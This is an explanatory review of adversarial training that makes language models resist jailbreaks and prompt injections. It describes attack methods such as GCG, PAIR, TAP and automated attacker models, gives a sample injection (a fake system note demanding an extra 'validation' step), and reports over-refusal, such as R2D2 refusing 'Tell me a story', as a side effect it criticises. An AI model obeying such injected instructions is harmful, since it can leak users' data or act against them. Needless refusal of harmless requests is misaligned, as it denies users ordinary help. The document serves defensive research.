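An image attack can raise a pixel by one brightness level, but text has no such small steps. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can only swap one whole token for another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes for a prompt.

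Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known automatic attack, can make only limited use of gradients. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings and uses it to shortlist replacement tokens. The gradient poorly predicts the effect of swapping one token for another, so GCG then runs the model on hundreds of candidates, keeps the best and repeats. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at hundreds of thousands of model runs for one attack. By comparison, ten-step PGD on an image needs ten forward-backward passes.

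It is also harder to tell whether an attack has worked on a language model than on an image classifier, because the model writes a free reply instead of choosing a label that is right or wrong. GCG avoids this problem by fixing a harmful reply in advance and raising its probability, although the model might do the same harm in other words. Other attacks generate a reply and use a second model to score it, which is slower and depends on the scorer.

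Simple scoring rules can misjudge whether an attack succeeded. SEP, a prompt injection benchmark, pairs each injected instruction with a word that should appear only if the model obeyed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, point out that this word can appear inside another, as "cat" does in "indicate". They checked 1,024 replies by hand and found that the word rule had counted 67 failed attacks as successes. When they also required a yes vote in all nine queries to three judge models, there were no errors.

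When a model is trained to resist jailbreaks, it can do well on harmful requests by refusing everything, because the right response to a harmful request is nearly always a refusal. Training and testing both need to include harmless requests to prevent this.

### Searching for prompts during training: R2D2

R2D2, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the HarmBench benchmark, runs GCG while the model trains. Xhonneux and colleagues call it the first adversarial training method to make a language model more robust to a variety of attacks. Its loss has three terms:

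minimise over θ the average of −log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(helpful reply | u)

Here x is a harmful request, δ is the suffix that GCG adds to it, and u is an ordinary request. GCG chooses δ to make the harmful reply more likely, so the attack maximises only the second term of the loss. The third term keeps the model from refusing everything.

R2D2 takes only five GCG steps per attack, but it tries 512 candidates at each step, for a total of 2,570 passes, counting forward and backward passes separately. On one A100 graphics processor, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 26 minutes for one update of a 7-billion-parameter model with a batch of 256. At that rate, the full 2,000 updates would take 36 days.

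### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with small steps on the embeddings:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇δ log p(harmful reply | x + δ))

This attack is projected gradient descent (PGD) with a target. A limit on the perturbation δ keeps each token's embedding close to its original value. For Mistral-7B, the limit is 5% of the average embedding's length. Ten steps take 20 passes through the model. One update on a batch of 64 takes 3.2 seconds, and a full run of 780 updates takes about 42 minutes.

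The method is called CAT. A variant, CAPO, uses a loss that compares the model with its original version and needs no ordinary requests in training. The paper's advertised 299-fold reduction in computation relative to R2D2 is for CAPO, and the reduction for CAT is about 700-fold.

An altered embedding usually matches no token, so no attacker could type it. The training is useful only if the robustness carries over to real text. The table shows attack success on 40 harmful requests for three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a request repeatedly based on the replies. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10.

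| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no adversarial training | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |

R2D2 stopped GCG, the attack used in its training, but not PAIR, whose success rate is given as 40% in the paper's text and 60% in its results table. CAT was trained without text attacks but resisted all three attacks.

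The R2D2 model refused more than half of a set of 40 harmless requests, including "Tell me a story". When requests began with "Could you please", it agreed both to tell a story and to explain bomb-making, so it had partly learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing.

Standard tests of ability missed this because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, R2D2 scored 61.7%, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and CAT refused 217.

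The benefit of training on embedding attacks varied between models. On Mistral-7B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but reduced PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-Mini, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time both before and after CAT, but never after CAPO. With 40 requests, a single request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

Two control experiments on Gemma show that the attacks used in training matter. CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points without any attack, but by 62.5 points with a single attack step and 52.5 points with ten. However, Xhonneux and colleagues tested the single-step version only against GCG. The sudden collapses seen in single-step adversarial training on images are a reason to test it more widely.

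Latent adversarial training, which two groups developed in 2024, perturbs the activations in a model's hidden layers. Later comparisons found that it blocks many attacks but also causes many needless refusals. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured these refusals with XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous. Latent training cut the share of safe questions answered from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested a published Llama 3 8B version and found a smaller drop, from 66.0% to 44.4%. The size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the model and the settings.

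Embedding attacks have been less useful against prompt injection. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on six versions of them, and injections succeeded 2.2–7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed templates. One version cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder form of MMLU, from 46.7% to 25.9%. However, the test favoured template training because it used fixed injections similar to the training templates. Against an attacker who adapts, training on embedding attacks might have worked better than training on templates.

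### Training an attacker alongside the model

A developer can also train a language model to write attacks, and keep training it as the defending model improves. Liu and colleagues do this with a single model that plays both sides, in a method called Self-RedTeam:

1. As attacker, the model receives a request and rewrites it. It disguises a harmful request and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
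2. As defender, the same model replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. WildGuard, a separate classifier, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the defender for safe replies and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker gets the opposite reward.

Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything loses half its games on refusals.

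Liu and colleagues prove that every reply is safe at a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In their simplified game, the defender can score zero by refusing every request, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it and push the score below zero, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. Here "safe" means safe according to the scoring model, and nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

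The table compares Qwen2.5-14B trained by self-play with the same model trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. WildJailbreak, WildGuardTest and HarmBench are collections of disguised harmful requests, and the requests in the harmless column are written in the same disguised style. AlpacaEval is the share of replies that a judge preferred to GPT-4o's.

| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
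|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, with ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

Self-play gave lower attack success than fixed attacks on all three collections, but scored two points lower on harmless requests. On a fourth collection of jailbreaks the two methods tied. The version without hidden reasoning was the safest of these on Qwen, but on Llama 3.1 8B it answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests, while the full method answered 93.6%.

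Self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks, but with ordinary conversations mixed in, both took about three and a half hours on Llama 3.1 8B.

Liu and colleagues also attacked the self-play models with methods that adapt to the target. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. These tests compare the self-play models with the original models, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from updating the attacks.

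Updating the defender during training likely helps by making the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar effect with human writers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, trained an attacker and a defender as separate models, without an outside judge. Each training prompt comes with a preferred and a dispreferred reply, and an attack scores highly if it makes the defender favour the dispreferred one. In each round, the attacker writes eight versions of a prompt, the defender trains on the most effective one, and the attacker learns to write more prompts like it.

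On Mistral-7B, updating the attacker made attacks much less successful. Plain harmful requests succeeded 11.25% of the time, compared with 31.25% when the attacker stayed fixed, and GCG succeeded 41.25% of the time, compared with 55%. But the model also refused 40.9% of safe XSTest questions, compared with 31.6% with a fixed attacker and 20% before any training. Some of the added safety may therefore be a general tendency to refuse. On Llama 3 8B, which was already hard to attack, updating the attacker did not change the success rate of plain requests or GCG, and it raised needless refusals by about one percentage point.

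### Covering more prompts: Distributional Adversarial Training

Perturbing a prompt's embeddings tests inputs close to that prompt but does not supply new ways of phrasing the request. Hu and colleagues argue that this is why well-defended models still fail on simple rewording, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it into a less common language. They split a model's remaining robust error into a part due to poor coverage, when the training set lacks prompts that people might really write, and a part due to poor search, when training misses the worst perturbation around the prompts it has.

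Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), addresses coverage with a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, so they produce a reply given a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also produce a prompt given a reply. The procedure is:

1. Take a harmful reply for each of 100 behaviours in HarmBench, and have the diffusion model LLaDA-8B fill in 1,000 prompts that might have led to it.
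2. Try all the prompts on the model to be defended, and keep the 16 per behaviour that draw the most harmful replies.
3. Train on these 1,600 prompts with CAT, perturbing their embeddings for 20 steps (40 for the larger model) before each update.

A penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary conversations helps preserve its usefulness. DAT thus combines stored attacks with a fresh inner maximisation.

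Hu and colleagues support the use of generated prompts with a bound:

| R_real − R_diffusion | ≤ 2Mε

R_real is the average worst-case loss over real prompts for harmful replies, and R_diffusion is the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. For a given reply, the total variation distance between real and generated prompts is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. ε is an upper bound on the average of this distance over replies.

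The proof uses the fact that if a function stays between −M and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2M times their total variation distance. Applying this to the worst-case loss for each reply and averaging over replies gives the bound.

The strength of this guarantee depends on ε, which Hu and colleagues did not measure. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2, so the two averages are within 2 of each other. With ε = 0.9, the bound is 18, which is nearly useless because the averages can't differ by more than 20. The filter in step 2 also changes the distribution of prompts, so the bound does not strictly apply to the 1,600 prompts used in training.

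The experiments are more informative because they test sampling and search separately. The table gives attack success on 100 harmful behaviours for Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N makes 1,000 random changes to spelling, capital letters and word order. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
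| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding search only (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The model was vulnerable to new phrasings when trained with search alone, and to random changes in spelling when trained on sampled prompts alone. Only the combination did well against both. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of behaviours after DAT, 93% after CAT and 75% after MixAT, which mixes embedding perturbations with GCG attacks. On Llama, the figure for MixAT was 77%. The Qwen model answered 46.4% of the XSTest questions after DAT and 54.4% after CAT.

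DAT's lead comes almost entirely from the inpainting attack, which resembles DAT's training data. Without that attack, CAT's highest figure on Llama is 13% and DAT's is 8%. The weakness to inpainting is real, because inpainting prompts written for Llama 3 8B also worked on other models much more often than GCG's did. But the main tests did not include the past-tense and translated requests that motivated DAT.

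Hu and colleagues also varied the number and quality of the sampled prompts used in training. With one prompt per behaviour, inpainting succeeded 54% of the time, and with 16 it succeeded 22% of the time. The 22% figure is lower than the 32% in the table, perhaps because these models also answered fewer harmless questions. When the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour were used, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single good prompt.

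### Prompt injection: fixed templates against 240 attempts

Training against prompt injection instead aims to make the model ignore the injected instruction and carry on with the user's task. The correct response is an ordinary helpful answer, so this training is less likely to make the model overcautious.

Meta-SecAlign, the strongest earlier defence that works by training the model itself, uses fixed templates. It takes an ordinary request with some accompanying text, such as an article to summarise, and inserts an instruction from another example at the start or end of that text. A special marker identifies the text as untrusted. The original, undefended model answers both the clean request and the inserted instruction, so nobody has to label replies by hand. Training then teaches the model to prefer the answer to the clean request over the answer to the inserted instruction.

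Chen and colleagues kept this set-up but searched for a stronger injection before each update. They adapted PAIR, using one Gemini model as the attacker and another as the judge. For each example, eight searches start from different templates. The judge scores the defended model's replies from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements, and the attacker rewrites its injections. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts in total, the highest-scoring injection goes into the training example, whether or not it worked.

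In a typical result, a programming task contains a fake system note that says the model must add an anagram of "fire" to pass a validation check.

They also changed the loss, as explained below. Meta-SecAlign's standard loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO). They tested against three adaptive attacks not used in training: a genetic algorithm and a branching search called TAP, each with up to 800 attempts, and PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, with 10 attempts.

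| Model | Training injections | Loss | Genetic | TAP | PISmith | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed templates | DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fresh, 240 attempts | DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fresh, 240 attempts | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | fixed templates | DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% |
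| Qwen3.6-27B | stored from the Llama run | DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | stored from the Llama run | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 9.2% |

A test with fixed injections would have missed nearly all of this. On six standard templates, attacks on Llama succeeded 1.8% of the time with Meta-SecAlign and 1.4% with the full new method.

The full method hardly changed the models' usefulness, measured by their average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Llama's average rose from 46.9% to 47.5%, and Qwen's from 88.9% to 89.1%.

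The search made about 4.6 million trial attacks, 240 for each of 19,157 examples. Training Llama took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors, or 288 GPU-hours, plus fees for the Gemini models. Half of the processors only generated responses to the trial attacks. Chen and colleagues estimate that the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about a GPU-minute per example, which would total about 320 GPU-hours for the attacks alone. Training Qwen on the stored injections took 7 hours on 8 processors, or 56 GPU-hours, although Qwen has more than three times as many parameters as Llama.

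### The effect of the new loss

DPO keeps a model close to a reference model, here the undefended original. To see why that causes trouble, let g be the logarithm of the good reply's probability minus that of the bad reply's, so that a higher g means a stronger preference for the good reply. Let g₀ be the same quantity for the undefended model. Both methods minimise −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), but they define m differently:

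- DPO: m = β · [ g(injected prompt) − g₀(injected prompt) ]
- SecPO: m = β · [ g(injected prompt) − g₀(clean prompt) ]

DPO compares the model with the original model under attack, when the original behaves badly, whereas SecPO uses the original model's behaviour on the clean prompt, which is what the developer wants. Both losses push the model in the same direction on each example, with a strength proportional to σ(−m).

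Suppose β is 0.1, as in the experiments, and the undefended model follows an injection, with g₀ at −40 on the injected prompt and +60 on the clean one. Once training has raised g to +10, DPO gives m = 5 and a strength of 0.7%, so its updates have nearly stopped. SecPO gives m = −5 and a strength of 99.3%, and its updates continue until the model prefers the good reply about as strongly as it would without the injection. In a run on fixed templates, the average log-probability of the bad reply fell to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO.

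In the earlier CAPO method, Xhonneux and colleagues also gave the reference model the unperturbed prompt, because training was unstable otherwise.

The table partly separates the effects of the two changes. With DPO as the loss throughout, stronger injections lowered mean attack success by 61 points on Llama and 55 on Qwen. Replacing DPO with the new loss lowered it by another 18 points on Llama and 29 on Qwen. The stronger injections therefore cut attack success by a factor of 3.2 on Llama and 2.4 on Qwen, and the new loss cut what remained by a factor of 2.7 on Llama and 4.1 on Qwen.

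These shares might change if the loss were changed first, but we can't tell because Chen and colleagues did not run the three adaptive attacks on a model trained with SecPO and fixed templates. They did test such a version of Llama with two attacks that use the model's internals. GCG succeeded 15.4% of the time on this version and 5.8% on the one trained on searched injections, so the search still helped. The other attack, which imitates the markers between messages, succeeded less often on the version trained with fixed templates (6.0%) than on the one trained on searched injections (10.6%).

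### Why stored injections worked

The Qwen results need explaining because training on stored attacks made small classifiers easier to fool in the earlier experiments. The results also extended to more complex tasks. On AgentDojo, which tests models that use tools such as email, the genetic attack succeeded in 78.8% of 80 cases against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the model trained on stored injections with SecPO. The remaining successful attacks often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task.

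The stored injections also helped with a different training method, SecOPD, a related defence for models that reason before answering. When Chen and colleagues used them in place of SecOPD's own simple injections and changed nothing else, the genetic attack's success rate on Qwen fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. On DTaP, a large benchmark of fixed but strong injections in agent tasks, attack success fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. This is the cleanest evidence that the injections themselves matter, because the loss stayed the same.

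One plausible reason is that the injections are ordinary language. A false claim that an extra step is required can work on many models, while a pixel perturbation is computed from one network's gradients. The search also ran against Llama as it improved, so the store contains attacks on many versions of the model.

The training target probably matters too. In the weak-pixel example, the stored perturbation was a clue to the correct label. An injected instruction contains no information about the correct reply, which is the answer to the clean prompt, so the model learns only to ignore it. The marker for untrusted text lets the model also ignore injections it has never seen. Chen and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

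They also did not train the same model on both fresh and stored injections, so it is unknown how much protection is lost by using old ones. With the DPO loss, the genetic attack succeeded more often against Qwen, trained on stored injections, than against Llama, trained on fresh ones (60.9% against 29.2%). PISmith succeeded less often against Qwen than against Llama (6.5% against 23.5%). The models differ in size and design, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the attacks' age. A developer with 56 GPU-hours available can still get most of the protection from the stored set, and a fresh search on Qwen would show how much is missing.

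## Developers' reports on deployed models

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all train their commercial language models to resist prompt injections and publish some of the results. These models increasingly work as agents that act for the user, so an injection can make them leak private data or spend the user's money. The reports cover far larger models than most of the experiments above, but they mainly compare one release with the next. Releases differ in many ways besides the attacks used in training, so the effect of those attacks is hard to isolate.

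### One round of attack and retraining on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind prepared Gemini 2.5. In their tests, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event that contains an injection. The conversation also contains a private detail, such as a passport number, and the attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that passes this detail to the attacker. The attacker can't see the conversation, so a single injection has to work in many conversations.

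The researchers built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated conversations involving many tools and many kinds of private data.
2. They ran three automated searches for injections that worked, then had a language model turn the results into many thousands of variants.
3. For each successful injection, they produced a safe reply by adding a warning to the prompt. A separate model checked that the reply carried out the user's request and ignored the injection.

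The searches were TAP, the branching search described earlier; Actor-Critic, in which one model writes injections and another suggests improvements; and Beam Search, which adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely. Shi and colleagues tested the finished model by running all three again. The table shows the success rate of the best injection from each search.

| Task | Search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
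|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The paper's headline reduction of 47% is an average drop of 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The training data included the email function but not the calendar one, and TAP remained almost as successful on the calendar task as before. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best injection, 2,160 compared with 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. Beam Search failed completely on the same task, so a developer who tested only with Beam Search would have thought the model safe.

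A test with stored attacks was similarly misleading. On 1,799 prompts containing injections made for Gemini 2.0, attack success fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used tools absent from the training data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had run no further tests.

On the calendar task, a simple warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, helped more than the training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But such a warning can also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

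### Attackers that learn

The attacking models in the Gemini searches did not improve with practice. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection several times before submitting it. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

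OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against this attacker, prioritising attacks that currently succeed. In December 2025, it responded to a newly discovered class of attacks by releasing a retrained agent to all Atlas users and strengthening the safeguards around the model. The post gives no attack success rates before or after the update and no results on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how well the method worked.

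Seven months later, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described a much larger attacker. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent commercial models. GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defending models that learned at the same time. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of strategies.

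The paper also includes a small controlled experiment, which is rare in developers' reports. It used direct prompt injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. The researchers trained copies of a smaller GPT-5-series model against three attackers:

- a fixed language model that wrote attacks without trying them out;
- a fixed language model that could test and refine its attacks on the defender;
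- an attacker that learned through self-play.

Training against the self-play attacker gave the fastest improvement and the highest final robustness on held-out tests. This supports training the attacker, but it does not compare stored attacks with fresh ones, because the second attacker could still search for attacks on the current defender even though its parameters were fixed.

### Between stored and fresh attacks

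The developers' methods form a cycle:

1. Search for attacks on existing models.
2. Keep the attacks that succeed, and perhaps generate variants of them.
3. Train the next version on these attacks along with ordinary data.
4. Search for attacks on the new version, to test it and to supply the next round.

Across releases, this resembles training on fresh attacks because each search targets newer models, but within a single training run it can be closer to training on stored attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, says that OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red therefore did not learn from GPT-5.6's improvement during GPT-5.6's training. Neither the paper nor the post specifies how often GPT-Red wrote new attacks or whether it could test them on GPT-5.6 during training.

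Rounds are much further apart than in PGD training, where the interval is a single update. Gemini 2.5 came one round after Gemini 2.0. OpenAI trained a series of stronger attackers over about six months and used them for each new commercial model. The first of these models was GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post. In the 20-round crowdworker experiment, adversarial examples overtook ordinary ones only after more than four rounds, so results from a single round may understate the method's value.

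Attacks found on one model can still help another, as the stored injections from the SecPO experiments did. But they can't cover weaknesses that first appear in the new version, which may remain until the next round. Developers can shorten that delay by searching for attacks continuously. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. It planned to keep running automated attacks while the model was in use.

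### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.6's failure rate varies widely by test. The version called Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, according to OpenAI's post. TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) that failure rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks, datasets and a type of task that were kept out of its training. For one of these tests, they divided GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 failed on between 11% and just under 50% of attacks in these tests.

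GPT-5.6 resisted some attacks far better than older models did. It resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had been trained to put the developer's instructions first, but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The two models also differ in general ability, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red.

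GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from a 2025 public competition, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of the same competition and succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. However, the scenarios were fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

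Some older tests had become too easy to show differences between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports results on known injections that matched those of earlier models. A month later, OpenAI retired its older tests of this kind because recent models resisted nearly all the attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a further round of GPT-Red training. In OpenAI's own tests of injections hidden in outside content, resistance rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, an 18-fold drop in failures. Gray Swan, a security testing firm, found a smaller improvement. On its set of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

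These figures use different measures, so they can be compared only roughly. If the 15 attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, or by a factor of 3.5. The gain looks much larger on tests that use OpenAI's own attacker, perhaps because it belongs to the same family of attackers that supplied the training data. Gray Swan's test is also imperfect because it uses stored attacks from earlier competitions, which the Gemini results show can miss serious weaknesses.

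OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from attackers that had not generated any training data and could adapt over several turns. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

### Separating the model from its safeguards

A deployed model usually has other defences around it, such as classifiers that scan incoming text for prompt injections. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic published results for its Claude browser extension that separate the model's own robustness from the effect of these other defences. Anthropic trains Claude by reinforcement learning on injections placed in simulated web pages, rewarding it for recognising and refusing them. Anthropic does not disclose in the post where these injections come from or how often it renews them.

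The test attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and combined techniques already known to work. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards was safer than Opus 4.5 with the old ones. If Anthropic had published only the results for complete systems, readers might have credited training with a gain that came mostly from better classifiers and changes to how Claude responds when they detect an attack. Even the figures for the models alone do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Opus 4.5 differs from the other models in much more than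 adversarial training.

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 with the new safeguards had an independent 1.4% chance of succeeding, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 76% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since successes tend to cluster in the more vulnerable scenarios.

Anthropic's 2026 models did better still. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, although it was broadly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's wider tests of attacks on agents. In July, it reported that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injections. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real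 use, there are so few that the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.3%.

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% both come from Gray Swan tests with 15 attempts, but they are a fair basis for ranking the two models only if the attacks and settings were also the same. OpenAI warns that scores are generally not directly comparable even between its own successive system cards, because it changes its tests and grading.

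### Ordinary performance

None of the three developers reports a serious loss of usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,392 on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, level with other leading models at the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training need not noticeably harm other abilities. OpenAI states in its post on GPT-Red that normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for needless refusals, but it gives no scores. Astra refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 while handling harmful ones more safely, and its length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical questions, rose from 60.5 to 64.7. Anthropic's browser post has no figures on ordinary tasks.

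These results make a large loss unlikely, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. Each new model benefits from better general training, which can outweigh any harm from adversarial training. For Astra, OpenAI also changed its pre-training data and its grading during reinforcement learning, and it describes further work on classifiers and the model's own refusals to prevent cyber abuse. Measuring the harm from adversarial training would require training a second copy of the model in the same way but without the attacks. The developers could run that comparison, at least on a smaller model, which is what OpenAI used to compare attackers.
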